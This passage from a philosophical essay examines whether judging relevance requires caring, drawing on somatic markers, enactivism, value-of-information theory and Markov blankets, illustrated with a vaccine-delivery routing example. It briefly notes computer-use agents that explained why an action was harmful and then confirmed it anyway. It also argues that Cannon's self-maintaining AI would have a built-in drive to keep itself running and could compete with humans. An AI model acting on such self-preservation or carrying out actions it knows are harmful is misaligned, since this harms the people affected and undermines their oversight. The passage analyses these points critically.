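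Later work casts doubt on both accounts. Chiu and colleagues counted the cards that students in the 2004 experiment took from each deck. Those who answered the original questions took an average of 27.0 cards from deck B, nearly as many as the 27.95 they took from deck D, but only 14.4 from deck A. Decks A and B lose the same amount, so players seem to have preferred decks that win often, and neither their feelings nor their knowledge seems to have given them much foresight. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies and found a correlation of .22 between anticipatory sweating and success at the game, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in players' success.

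Even if the somatic marker hypothesis withstands these objections, the game tests very little of what makes the frame problem hard. The player sees four decks and the result of every card, and has almost nothing else to think about, because the experimenters have already picked out the relevant facts. A patient who knows that deck B is bad and takes another card from it has found the relevant fact but failed to act on it. The computer-use agents failed in a similar way when they stated why an action was harmful and then confirmed the action.

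The patients' remaining abilities count against the caring reading. Ransom points out that in the laboratory they find reasonable solutions to moral, social and practical problems and show no loss of theoretical reasoning. Solving a moral problem requires noticing which of its features matter. So people whose markers have supposedly failed can still tell what is relevant, at least when the problem isn't their own and an experimenter has described it to them.

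The patients, however, had working emotions for years before the damage, and those years shaped what they know and how they recall it. Their ability to go on judging relevance when feelings no longer help in the usual way doesn't show that a mind that had never felt anything could have learned to do it.

### Does the feeling depend on the context?

Ransom also has an objection that doesn't depend on the experiments. An agent has to recognise which situation it is in, which Wheeler calls the inter-context part of the frame problem. Ransom argues that the agent can't rely on feelings to do this, because most things arouse different feelings in different situations. A knife is useful when you are making supper but threatening in other circumstances. A test frightens a student who hasn't studied. Darwin remarked that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, though people find neither soup nor beards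 disgusting by themselves.

The agent therefore has to know the situation before it can have the right feeling. Whatever process identifies the situation has then already picked out what is relevant, which the feeling was supposed to do.

A defender might point to things that do arouse the same feeling in every situation. A rabbit that sees a hawk diving at it will run, whatever it was doing before. Ransom replies that humans encounter few such things, and that the rabbit's response is more like a reflex than the flexible intelligence that the frame problem is about.

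Ransom thinks emotions probably do help once the agent knows what situation it is in, as one rule of thumb among several. Even then, emotions aren't the only thing that narrows the options. Most people leave a private helicopter out of their plans for getting to work because they don't have one. Some decisions arouse no useful feeling even though the result matters to the person deciding. People also act against their feelings, for instance when they go to a horror film or refuse a cigarette they would enjoy.

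Barth (2024), in *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?*, goes further and concludes that nothing context-dependent can play more than a trivial part in a solution. That would rule out much besides emotion, and Seager's defence of de Sousa suggests why it may be too strong. Seager notes that perception depends on context too. In a well-known illusion, two squares on a board are the same shade of grey, but the one in shadow looks lighter. The visual system adjusts for the shadow without anyone first having to identify the scene by some other means and supply that information.

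Vision seems to work out the shadow and the shade together, using each to help determine the other. Fear might work the same way. Someone who meets a stranger holding a knife may see the grip, feel a first twinge of alarm, look at the stranger's face, and become either terrified or relieved. The feeling and the recognition of the situation develop together. The weakest part of Ransom and Barth's case is that it requires one to be finished before the other starts.

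But this reply supports de Sousa more than it supports the caring reading. The mechanisms that correct for shadow are simple, low in the visual system, and have no stake in grey squares. If they can handle context, doing so doesn't require feeling. Seager would disagree, because he holds that all perception is emotional. He suspects that animals first perceived what was good or bad for them, and only later perceived neutral properties as signs of it. This is a plausible history of animals, but it doesn't tell us whether something that never evolved could learn to sort the world by a different route.

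Majeed keeps de Sousa's conclusion but changes the explanation. A system that works in isolation ignores what the person already knows, but it still takes in information from the senses and doesn't rank it, so isolation can't explain why one fact stands out. Majeed thinks the explanation is *valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a feeling. People attend to things that feel good or bad and neglect the rest.

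Isolation has a smaller role in Majeed's account, where it only stops beliefs from overriding the feeling. He imagines a woman walking down a dark alley who believes in appreciating beauty wherever she finds it. Yellow light from a streetlamp shines on the wet pavement, but an unfamiliar noise takes over her attention despite this belief. For the same reason, people can keep fearing a neighbour's dog that they judge harmless. Feelings can pick out the wrong facts as firmly as the right ones, and Bechara and colleagues note that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks.

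Majeed says that feelings mostly point to the right things because evolution and culture have already selected the biases that led to success. A feeling applies the result of that selection when a person has to choose, but a number could do this too. Suppose a routing program works like the journey-time program, except that it ranks checks by how often each kind has saved a shipment. If checking bridge notices has often saved shipments, the program will check them early without feeling uneasy. Its ranking is goal-relative, because someone has to specify that a saved shipment counts as a success, but shipments don't have to matter to the program.

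De Sousa's supporters could call the number a kind of feeling because it does what a feeling does. On that definition, any program with learned priorities cares about outcomes, and the claim that judging relevance requires caring means little more than that an agent needs a learned way of ranking what to look at. If feeling instead means something the program lacks, the argument from mechanism shows how animals find what is relevant but doesn't rule out other ways of finding it.

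### Is anything relevant to a machine?

John Haugeland ended his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language* by saying that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought that people understand stories and conversations partly because they have lives that can go well or badly. On this view, without caring there is nothing for facts to be relevant to, so caring is more than a quick way of finding the relevant ones.

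Dreyfus had already rejected the suggestion of adding a utility function to a database, and in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) he explains why he thinks telling a computer what is good and bad would not solve this problem. Suppose a computer has a list of neutral facts about a hammer, such as its weight and shape, and a programmer adds that the hammer is useful for driving nails. The computer now has one more fact whose relevance it must work out, so the programmer has made the problem slightly bigger.

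In Dreyfus's view, which he takes largely from Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, skilled people see what to do without first working it out from neutral facts, because their bodies, needs and practice already make certain actions stand out. A carpenter at work reaches for the hammer while hardly noticing it as an object, and thinks about it only when it is missing or too heavy. Dreyfus concludes that a machine that found things significant in the way people do would need a model of a body very like ours, with needs, pleasures and pains, and of the culture we grow up in.

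Dreyfus's objection works well against programs that store values as statements, but less well against learned priorities. The routing program doesn't have to look up the priority of bridge notices and then decide whether that priority is relevant, because the priority determines where it looks. Dreyfus could answer that this works only for a narrow job that people have set up in advance. He may be right, but that is a testable claim about how far such a program can go.

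Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) call the general ability *relevance realization*. Seager lists five problems that they trace to it: general problem solving, acting in a complicated environment, categorizing, communicating, and being rational. In each case, a system succeeds only if it ignores almost everything. Vervaeke and colleagues don't think there can be a scientific theory of which things are relevant, because relevant things have nothing in common. They compare this with biology, where Darwin explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings without listing features that all fit organisms share. Science can explain the process of finding what is relevant, which they describe as a continual balancing of opposed demands.

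One of these balances is between using what one already knows and trying something new. Maia and McClelland use it to explain why card players who knew the good decks still took cards from the others. They say any agent uncertain about its payoffs has to strike this balance. This includes computer programs, so the balancing alone doesn't require life or feeling.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues argue that only living things can judge what is relevant. They say an algorithm works on a problem that somebody has already defined. The world doesn't come divided into defined problems, so an organism has to turn a vague situation into one before it can solve anything. They think it can do this because it has goals that come from within, which it has because it produces and maintains itself. The argument extends the claim in *Artificial intelligence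 is algorithmic mimicry* that nothing is intrinsically relevant to an algorithm.

Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how things become relevant to a living organism. A cell makes its own components, which in turn make the cell. To stay alive, it must take in some substances and get rid of others, so it has to respond differently to what sustains it and what harms it. The philosopher Evan Thompson calls staying alive the organism's "concern". Sugar is food only for something that can digest it, so it becomes relevant only when there is an organism to which it makes a difference.

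"Relevant to" can refer to the being a fact matters to or the being that picks it out. A bacterium is both when it detects sugar, and sugar seems relevant to it in a way that nothing is relevant to a truck's computer. In human work, though, these are often different beings. A swelling on a cow's left side is relevant because of the cow's needs, but a vet can tell that it is a sign of danger, even though the vet has a different kind of stomach and will be fine whatever happens to the cow.

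Jaeger and colleagues could point out that the vet is also alive and cares about something, even if only the fee, so the example doesn't prove that a lifeless system could do a vet's job. But it shows that a judge need not share the stake that makes a fact relevant. If that stake can belong to someone else, we need a further reason to think that the judge must have a stake of its own.

Their further reason is that a system with no goals of its own can't turn a vague situation into a defined problem. If so, such systems should do badly outside situations that people have prepared for them. Seager thought driverless cars supported this prediction. He describes the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in 2018. Its makers had turned off the emergency braking because it failed to tell what was relevant and kept reacting to things like plastic bags.

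Driverless cars have improved since then. Waymo now carries passengers in them in several US cities, and in its published safety studies they had fewer injury crashes than human drivers over comparable distances. People decided what the cars should learn and where they should drive. But the cars meet many combinations of events that nobody listed beforehand, and they usually respond to the right ones with nothing of their own at stake, so if a stake is necessary, it must be for something harder than city driving.

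### Cannon's argument from relevance to kinds of being

Cannon draws a practical conclusion from the enactive view, which is the name for this approach to life and mind. If what is relevant depends on the sort of being one is, then an AI system will find the same things relevant as people do only if it is the same sort of being. The argument has two steps:

1. What is relevant to an entity determines what has value for it.
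2. The kind of being an entity is determines what is relevant to it.
3. So the kind of being an entity is determines what has value for it.
4. Beings of similar kinds share values.
5. So if AI systems and humans were beings of similar kinds, they would share values.

Cannon therefore proposes making AI as similar to humans as possible. It would have a body, live in a physical and social environment, extend its reach with tools, and maintain itself as a living thing that can die.

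According to these premises, what is relevant to us wouldn't be relevant for a machine unlike us, and so wouldn't have value for it. But they don't rule out that the machine could work out what is relevant to us. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that a machine that cares about nothing could list the right checks for the vaccine delivery. The argument supports the caring reading only with the added premise that nobody can pick out a relevant fact without having the stake that makes it relevant, and the vet is a counterexample to that premise.

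The premises have problems too. What is relevant to an agent doesn't determine what has value for it, because two agents can find the same facts relevant and want opposite results. Suppose a saboteur is choosing the truck's route and wants the vaccines to get warm. The saboteur needs to know whether the bridge will close just as much as the clinic does.

Premise 2 is also too strong, because the clinic's manager and the conservation officer are the same kind of being, yet the nests are relevant to only one of them. Cannon could weaken the premise to say that our nature partly determines what is relevant for us. That is surely true, since a being that didn't need to breathe would have little reason to worry about smoke. But it supports only the weaker conclusion that similar beings will have some values in common.

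The enactive account also has trouble explaining the conservation officer, whose own survival doesn't depend on the birds. One can say that the officer's concern for the birds grew out of older concerns through evolution, upbringing and culture. But the need to stay alive is then only the distant origin of that concern, and no longer settles which facts are relevant.

Premise 4 is the weakest, and Cannon more or less gives it up. He notes that humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten their own existence, so making AI similar to humans wouldn't guarantee that it shared our values. He adds that the more a machine resembled a person, the more it would lose the advantages of being a tireless machine.

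Cannon's proposal also raises a safety problem. Cannon begins with Stuart Russell's remark that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, a warning that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep itself running. The kind of machine Cannon proposes would have that reason from the start, since its concern for its own survival would be the source of everything it found relevant. Sharing our sense of relevance wouldn't make it safe, because it could compete with us for the things we both found relevant, as two hungry people may fight over the last loaf.

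## What does decision theory say makes a fact worth knowing?

Decision theory has a formula for what a fact is worth to someone facing a choice. It uses probabilities and a utility function to calculate how much better the chooser can expect to do by learning the fact first. It has no term for feelings or survival. Working through it shows how much of a relevance judgment depends on values and how much on forecasting.

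### Putting a price on a fact

An option's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is if the agent takes that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an option, o is an outcome and U(o) is that outcome's utility. An agent that has to choose now should take the option with the highest total.

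Suppose the agent can first ask a question whose possible answers are E₁, E₂ and so on. After hearing the answer, it will take whichever option is then best. The *value of information* is what it gains, on average, by asking:

VOI(E) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

The first term is the expected utility of looking before choosing, and the second is the expected utility of choosing straight away. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits Howard with first defining this quantity in 1966.

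A year later the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that the value of free information is never negative for an ideal agent. Call the option that looks best now a*. Whatever the answer turns out to be, the agent can still take a*, so the best option after each answer is at least as good as a* is after that answer:

maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ EU(a* | Eₖ)

If we average both sides over the possible answers, the left side becomes the expected utility of looking first. The right side becomes EU(a*), because the average of a*'s expected utility after each answer equals its expected utility now. So looking first is at least as good as choosing straight away.

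The two are equal only if a* is still a best option after every possible answer. A fact therefore has positive value exactly when some possible answer would make the agent do better by switching from a* to another option. This is what it means for a fact to be relevant to a goal, and the value also measures how relevant the fact is.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. You can work out the probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given everything you know. If a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good answered that you can expect to bet better with it. Torsell shows that others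 had reached similar results earlier, among them Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954.

Good's answer matters to the dispute about values because it justifies gathering evidence by its effect on choices. If someone makes no choices, or is indifferent to all the results of their choices, his answer gives them no reason to gather evidence.

The proof holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion plainly false and reviews its assumptions. Looking must not change what the agent is asking about, as it may if a drone sent to look for nests scares off the birds. The agent must also revise its probabilities correctly when it gets the answer, and "free" must mean that looking has no drawback the agent recognises, including lost time. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem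 for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence that only makes the agent more or less confident, such as a crackling radio message that probably said the bridge was shut.

### Two managers and one truck

In the vaccine delivery example, the bridge on the coast road will close with probability 0.2. Birds are nesting beside that road with probability 0.5, and the two facts are independent.

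The clinic's first manager cares only about the vaccines. This manager assigns a utility of 100 to taking the coast road when the bridge is open, 0 to taking it when the bridge is closed, and 70 to going inland. The coast road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is higher than the 70 for going inland, so without further information the truck should take the coast road.

If the agent checks the bridge first, 80% of the time it will find the bridge open and take the coast road, which is then worth 100. The other 20% of the time it will go inland, which is worth 70. The average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. Without checking, the coast road is worth 80, so checking the bridge is worth 94 − 80 = 14. Checking for nests is worth nothing, because the coast road is worth 80 to this manager with or without birds.

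A second manager has the same beliefs but subtracts 40 if the truck takes the coast road while birds are nesting there. The average deduction is 20, which lowers the expected value of the coast road to 60, so the truck should go inland, which is worth 70. If the agent learns that the bridge is open, the coast road is worth 100 − 20 = 80 and the agent switches to it. Finding out whether the bridge is open therefore gives an expected value of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78, a gain of 8. If the agent learns that there are no nests, the coast road is worth 80 and the agent switches to it, but if there are nests it stays inland. Finding out whether there are nests therefore gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75, a gain of 5.

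| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without looking | Coast road, 80 | Inland road, 70 |
| Expected utility after checking the bridge | 94 | 78 |
| Expected utility after checking for nests | 80 | 75 |
| Value of checking the bridge | 14 | 8 |
| Value of checking for nests | 0 | 5 |

The managers agree about every probability, yet different facts are relevant to each of them. The agent could not learn which column to use by improving its forecasts. So if relevance means value of information, the goal-relative reading is correct.

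The value of a check also depends on the agent's beliefs. If the first manager were certain the bridge was open, the formula would give the bridge check a value of zero, even if the bridge was about to close. As the probability of closure rises from zero, the check's value rises too, and it peaks at 21 when the probability reaches 0.3 and the two roads are equally good in expectation. Above 0.3, the manager would go inland without checking, so the check helps only if it shows that the bridge is open. Forecasting skill thus affects what an agent looks into, but only in combination with the utilities.

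The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent will learn. For the second manager, checking both the bridge and the nests gives an expected utility of 82, a gain of 12, which is less than the sum of the checks' separate values, 8 + 5. Two checks can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the inland road were worth 85 to this manager instead of 70. Neither check alone would be worth anything, because the coast road would be worth only 80 after one piece of good news. With both checks, the agent would find the bridge open and the birds absent 40% of the time, and could then take the coast road for 100. The two checks together would be worth 6, but an agent that evaluated them one at a time would dismiss both.

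Engineers face the same difficulty when they decide which sensors a vehicle needs. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* counts a combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs as relevant if leaving out any part of it would make the system do worse. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing needs to detect whether anyone wants to cross, but not the colour of their shirts. If the car is also meant to save time, the size of the group matters too, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker.

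Often more than one combination of facts is sufficient. Suppose a car has to work out its average acceleration and can observe its position, its speed and the time, but its position readings go wrong in the rain. If it might rain, the car needs speed and time. If rain can be ruled out, position and time are also enough. Since either combination would then do, the paper calls each one only *weakly relevant*. It reserves "relevant" for cases with no alternative.

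### What holds whatever anyone wants

Some results about the value of information hold for any utility function. Suppose a fact is independent of every listed outcome whichever option the agent takes, so that P(o | a, Eₖ) = P(o | a) for each outcome o, option a and answer Eₖ. Then learning the answer does not change the expected utility of any option, so the fact by itself is worth zero.

Everitt and colleagues turn this idea into a test for diagrams. Each diagram has a node for each fact, one for the decision and at least one for utility, with arrows showing what influences what. In one of their examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's high school affects the quality of their education and so their grades, while the example assumes that gender has no effect. Every path from gender to the utility of an accurate prediction is blocked, so learning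 an applicant's gender has no value. The high school has an open path, so it could be worth knowing.

A path can also be blocked by something the agent already observes. For example, a storm warning is useful if storms close the bridge. But once the agent knows whether the bridge will be closed, the warning adds nothing unless the storm affects the delivery in some other way.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the test finds every fact that the diagram alone can show to be worthless. If the test doesn't rule a fact out, there is some set of probabilities and utilities under which learning it would help. Showing that a fact is useful to a particular decision-maker therefore requires their probabilities and utilities as well as the diagram.

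A second result compares sources of information. Suppose the bridge operator issues a bulletin, and a dispatcher hears it over a bad radio and sometimes mishears "open" as "closed". The radio version is a *garbling* of the bulletin, because anyone with the bulletin could imitate it by adding random errors, without checking the bridge again. The radio version can't be more useful than the bulletin to anybody, since someone with the bulletin could always add the errors and decide as they would have with the radio.

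The statistician David Blackwell proved the harder converse, that if one source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision and utility function, the second must be a garbling of the first. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many possible results. The resulting ordering is the closest thing in decision theory to a ranking of information that doesn't depend on anyone's values.

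Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of sources unranked, though. A bridge bulletin and a bird survey are not garblings of each other, so which one is better depends on who is using them. Even two sources about the same bridge may not be comparable. One alarm might sound before every closure but also on a quarter of the days when the bridge stays open, while another never sounds falsely but misses half the closures. Blackwell notes that when there are only two possibilities, the comparison depends only on these two kinds of error.

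With the same 0.2 chance of closure, the first alarm is worth 3 and the second nothing to a manager who values the inland road at 95. This manager will go inland unless the coast road is certain to be open, and only the first alarm's silence can establish that. For a manager who values the inland road at 30, the first alarm is worth nothing and the second is worth 3, because this manager will leave the coast road only if the bridge is very likely to close. Both managers want to know whether the bridge will close, but they disagree about which alarm is more useful.

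### Is choosing the list of outcomes a value judgment?

Both results assume that someone has already chosen which outcomes to distinguish. The zero-value result, for instance, depends on the *outcome space*, the list of outcomes that the decision model distinguishes. If the list contains only "vaccines arrive cold" and "vaccines arrive warm", the driver's birthday is independent of everything on it. A proof that uses no utilities then shows that knowing the birthday is worth zero to every possible manager.

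Suppose we add "driver gets home for a birthday dinner" to the list, which makes the coast road worth 15 points more on the driver's birthday. Finding out the date is still worth nothing to the first manager, because the truck was going to take the coast road anyway. For the second manager, the coast road would rise from 60 to 75 on the birthday and beat the inland road by 5 points. If the birthday is equally likely to be any day of the year, the check is worth 5/365, or about 0.014, to the second manager. It was worth nothing to either manager before the addition to the list, which changed no fact about the world.

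There is a good argument that listing the outcomes is itself a value judgment. A model that doesn't distinguish between two results has to give them the same utility, so leaving the dinner off the list has the same effect as including it and giving it no weight. Torsell describes the outcomes in Savage's theory as the states of affairs that the agent "ultimately cares about", which implies that a person has to know what they care about before they can list any outcomes.

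Listing every outcome in full detail, down to the position of each pebble on the road, would not avoid the judgment. Hardly any fact would then be independent of every outcome, so the zero-value result would exclude almost nothing. Someone would still have to decide that pebbles don't matter and assign equal utility to outcomes that differ only in where the pebbles are.

The person or program that lists the outcomes doesn't have to be the one that judges which outcomes matter, though. A clerk might copy them from a form, or a program might list whatever the truck's sensors record. In the second case, perhaps nobody decided that the driver's dinner was unimportant. The resulting model still leaves it out, just as if someone had, and an agent that uses the model will never ask about it. So the outcome space always works like a valuation, whether or not anyone intended one. This fits the goal-relative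 reading well, but it doesn't show that the system using the list must have goals or care about anything.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Someone also has to supply the list of candidate facts, because the formula gives the value of checking the bridge only after someone has thought of checking it.

Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its standard form, wanted people to use it only in what he called *small worlds*. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. Savage says that even planning a picnic or playing chess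 by the "look before you leap" principle is beyond our power, in a passage his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

The rules of chess fix every possible position, so the game is difficult only because there are too many positions to go through. Planning a picnic is difficult because nobody has a complete list of what might happen.

Binmore explains why Savage was so strict. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent, but they don't specify where the probabilities come from. On Binmore's reading, people start with gut feelings, work out what these imply for every piece of news they might receive, and revise the feelings until they no longer conflict. The formula applies after this work is done. By then they have already considered every fact that could matter, so in a small world the formula gives the value of facts that the agent has found by some other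 means.

In a large world, an event may occur whose implications the agent never explored. Binmore argues that the agent would be foolish not to think again at that point, and that it may then reasonably reverse earlier judgments. If a landslide that nobody had imagined blocks the inland road, the agent has no stored probability to adjust, so it needs a new model.

Economists call the failure to consider a possibility *unawareness*, which differs from thinking the possibility unlikely. Suppose the second manager's agent has never heard of birds nesting beside roads. It thinks the coast road is worth 80 and takes it, though by the manager's standards the road is worth only 60. If someone mentions birds, the agent will realise that the inland road is better and gain 10 points before anyone has looked for a nest. Looking would then add the 5 points in the table. The larger gain comes from becoming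 aware of the possibility, and the agent could not have calculated that gain beforehand.

Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, shows that in certain models these two values always add up to the same total. For example, suppose a kiosk can stock sun hats or umbrellas, and sun and rain are equally likely. Stocking only the right item for the weather earns $200, and stocking only the wrong one earns nothing. An owner who has never thought of rain stocks only hats and averages $100. An owner who is aware of both possibilities stocks a mixture that earns, say, $140 in any weather, and one who also knows what the weather will be earns $200. Awareness is therefore worth $40 and information $60. If the mixture earned $180, awareness would be worth $80 and information $20, which still add up to $100. The better the owner can prepare for both kinds of weather at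 once, the more awareness is worth and the less information adds.

The result depends on how one models unawareness. Quiggin also describes an owner who doesn't distinguish between sun and rain and therefore considers only stock that sells equally well in both. That owner would choose the mixture with or without knowing the difference, so becoming aware of it would be worth nothing without a forecast.

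Good's guarantee that looking never hurts can fail when an agent is unaware of some possibilities. In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis describes an agent who has correct probabilities for everything he is aware of and who understands his options and payoffs. Information can still make his decisions worse, because what he observes also changes what he is aware of, and he misreads what that change reveals. The guarantee therefore holds for an agent that already has the right list of possibilities.

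### The cost of working it out

An agent that has a complete list still has to do the arithmetic. Good extended his theorem to memory by treating a look at one's own records as another kind of observation. As long as looking takes practically no time or effort, a rational agent should continue until it has used everything it knows. An agent with limited time that does this can fail as Dennett's robots did, by still reasoning when the bomb goes off.

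To correct for this, an agent can subtract the loss caused by checking a fact from the fact's value, but it has to calculate that value first. If checking the bridge would delay the first manager enough to lose 3 points, the check is still worth making, because its value is 14. An agent that calculated the value of every fact it could look up would get zero for nearly all of them, and it would be as late as R2D1.

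Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that computing the value of information is #P-complete, even in a simple model where one hidden cause produces several independent clues. Problems in this class are as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. Choosing the best set of observations is harder still (NP^PP-hard) when the model's variables form a branching network without loops.

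They do give efficient methods for variables arranged in a chain, such as a series of readings from one sensor over time. An earlier paper, *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), uses random sampling to select observations nearly as well as possible in a wider range of models. However, it measures success by how much uncertainty the observations remove and does not consider utilities.

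Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, make the cost of thinking part of the problem. They suppose that a person's knowledge forms a huge network of causes and effects, P, and that the person answers a given question with a smaller network, P*, that leaves most of it out. The smaller network gives less accurate answers but is cheaper to use. The best one minimises the sum of the two losses:

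KL(P || P*) + c(P*)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the small network's answer to the question is from the full network's answer. The second term is a penalty for using the small network, such as a fixed amount for each variable in it. Icard and Goodman also give a version that measures the first term as a loss in expected utility.

One of their examples is about the weather. Each day the air pressure is high or low, it stays the same the next day with probability 0.9, and people see sun or clouds, which indicate the pressure correctly 80% of the time. In principle, all past observations bear on tomorrow's pressure, but each day adds less than the one after it. If the model is penalized 0.02 for each day it includes, the best model includes at most three days, even when the weather is made more or less persistent, so older observations are relevant but not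 worth using.

Leaving facts out of a model can improve a decision. Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and you have to guess whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, or she may have lost her usual gloves. In one of Icard and Goodman's cases, the full model puts the probability of a bicycle at about 0.67, while a model that ignores the lost gloves puts it at about 0.96, which is far too high. Suppose you guess by imagining a single situation, drawn at random according to your model. With the full model, you will often imagine no bicycle and guess wrong. With the less accurate model, you will nearly always guess that she has her bicycle, and be right about 10 percentage points more often.

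Icard and Goodman compare their account with evidence about how people reason. People tend to ignore other possible causes when asked how likely an effect is given one cause, but pay more attention to them when asked to diagnose the cause of an effect. Icard and Goodman find that ignoring alternatives reduces accuracy much more in diagnosis, so on average people seem to leave them out where it does less harm. But for an agent that guesses from a single imagined situation, ignoring alternatives reduces accuracy more in prediction. People also ignore alternatives in some individual cases where doing so leads to serious errors.

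This account specifies which facts a bounded agent ought to consider, but not how the agent can find them. Icard and Goodman say that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view and leaves open how a mind selects the right small model when it needs one. Comparing a small model with the full one requires consulting the full one, which is what the agent was trying to avoid. One solution is to make the comparison beforehand for whole classes of problems. Icard and Goodman suggest that people may do something like this, responding to general features of a question, such as whether it calls for a prediction or a diagnosis. The routing program's learned ranking of checks saves calculation in a similar way.

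The accuracy version of their formula uses no utilities for outcomes, but it still isn't a purely epistemic account of relevance. Someone has to pick the question, as with the journey-time program, and the formula needs an exchange rate between accuracy and effort. In the weather example, that rate is 0.02 per day, which Icard and Goodman call arbitrary. Someone using the forecast to decide whether to launch a rocket would presumably think harder about it than someone choosing a hat.

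### The calculator and the utility function

The truck example shows that the formula needs a utility function as input. Someone might conclude that whoever judges relevance must have values. The main reply is that whoever does the calculation can use someone else's utility function.

A single program could produce both columns of the table. It would list the bridge but not the nests if given the first manager's numbers, and both if given the second's. It could do the same for a thousand managers with different goals without sharing any of those goals, and many of them conflict, so it couldn't share them all. The procedure in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* works this way. Engineers provide a model of the world and a list of goals in order of priority, and the procedure determines which observations and knowledge the vehicle needs to meet those goals. They run it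 while designing the vehicle, before there is a vehicle on the road to pursue them.

The formula requires a goal, but it doesn't require the calculator, or any other being, to hold that goal. A defender of the value-laden view can answer that the numbers must have come from someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, utilities measure preferences, and to prefer one option to another is, roughly, to find it more desirable or choice-worthy. People usually do get utility functions from preferences, but an engineer could also pick one at random, like the journey-time program's target, and the formula would work just as well.

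It does not require feeling either. Savage proved that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, the person can be described as maximising expected utility. The utilities summarise what the person would choose. A manager who dreads harming birds and one who coldly follows company policy on wildlife could both subtract 40, and the same facts would be relevant for both.

The reply is strongest when the manager has supplied a complete set of numbers, which real managers can't do. The second manager has said how bad it would be to disturb a nest, but not how bad it would be to block an ambulance or drive through a flooded village. An agent that encounters either possibility must ask the manager or estimate what the manager would say. Estimating requires knowing what the manager values, which is different from valuing it. But before the agent can ask or estimate, it has to notice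 that blocking the ambulance might matter to a manager who never mentioned it.

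## Can a fact be relevant apart from anyone's goals?

A manager who has never mentioned ambulances has not given the agent a utility value for blocking one. If some facts were relevant regardless of anyone's goals, the agent could start with those and add the manager's values later. Several mathematically sound definitions of relevance leave out goals, but most of them can rank facts only after someone has named a target, the particular thing the facts must bear on.

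### Definitions that need a target

The simplest is *probabilistic relevance*. A fact F bears on a hypothesis H when learning F changes the probability of H:

P(H | F) ≠ P(H)

This is relevance to the world for one particular H. Suppose a storm warning raises the probability that the coast-road bridge will close from 0.2 to 0.6. The warning is relevant to the closure, and one measure of its relevance is the size of the change, 0.4. This measure doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the bridge open, though it does depend on what the agent already knows. If the agent has already read the bridge operator's decision, the warning may add nothing.

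F is *causally relevant* to H when making F true, as opposed to finding out that it is true, would change the probability of H. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with a "do" operator:

P(H | do(F)) ≠ P(H | do(not F))

Suppose an electric sign on the coast road lights up when the bridge closes. If the sign is lit, the bridge is almost certainly closed, but switching the sign on by hand would not close the bridge. The sign is therefore probabilistically but not causally relevant to the closure, while the wind is both. A driver choosing a road can rely on the sign, but an engineer who wants to keep the bridge open should ignore it and study the wind. So even the choice between these two definitions depends on one's goal.

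Pearl also introduced the *Markov blanket*, in 1988. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket of a target T if, once you know everything in B, no other variable X in the model is informative about T:

P(T | B, X) = P(T | B)

The useful Markov blanket is the smallest one. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, it normally consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects.

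Surprisingly, the blanket also includes the other causes of a variable's effects. Suppose the inland road is busy exactly when the bridge is closed or there is a football match. The bridge is closed with probability 0.2 and there is a match with probability 0.1, independently. If the agent learns that the road is busy, the probability that the bridge is closed rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. If it then learns that there is a match, the probability falls back to 0.2, because the match accounts for the traffic. If it learns instead that there is no match, the bridge must be closed. The match therefore belongs in the bridge's blanket, even though it has no influence on the bridge.

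Fodor thought nobody could specify in advance what might turn out to be relevant. A Markov blanket does specify this, but only for one target and only among the variables already in the model. The café's lunch sales and the number of nests have Markov blankets too, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose the bridge as the target instead.

### Two definitions that seem to need none

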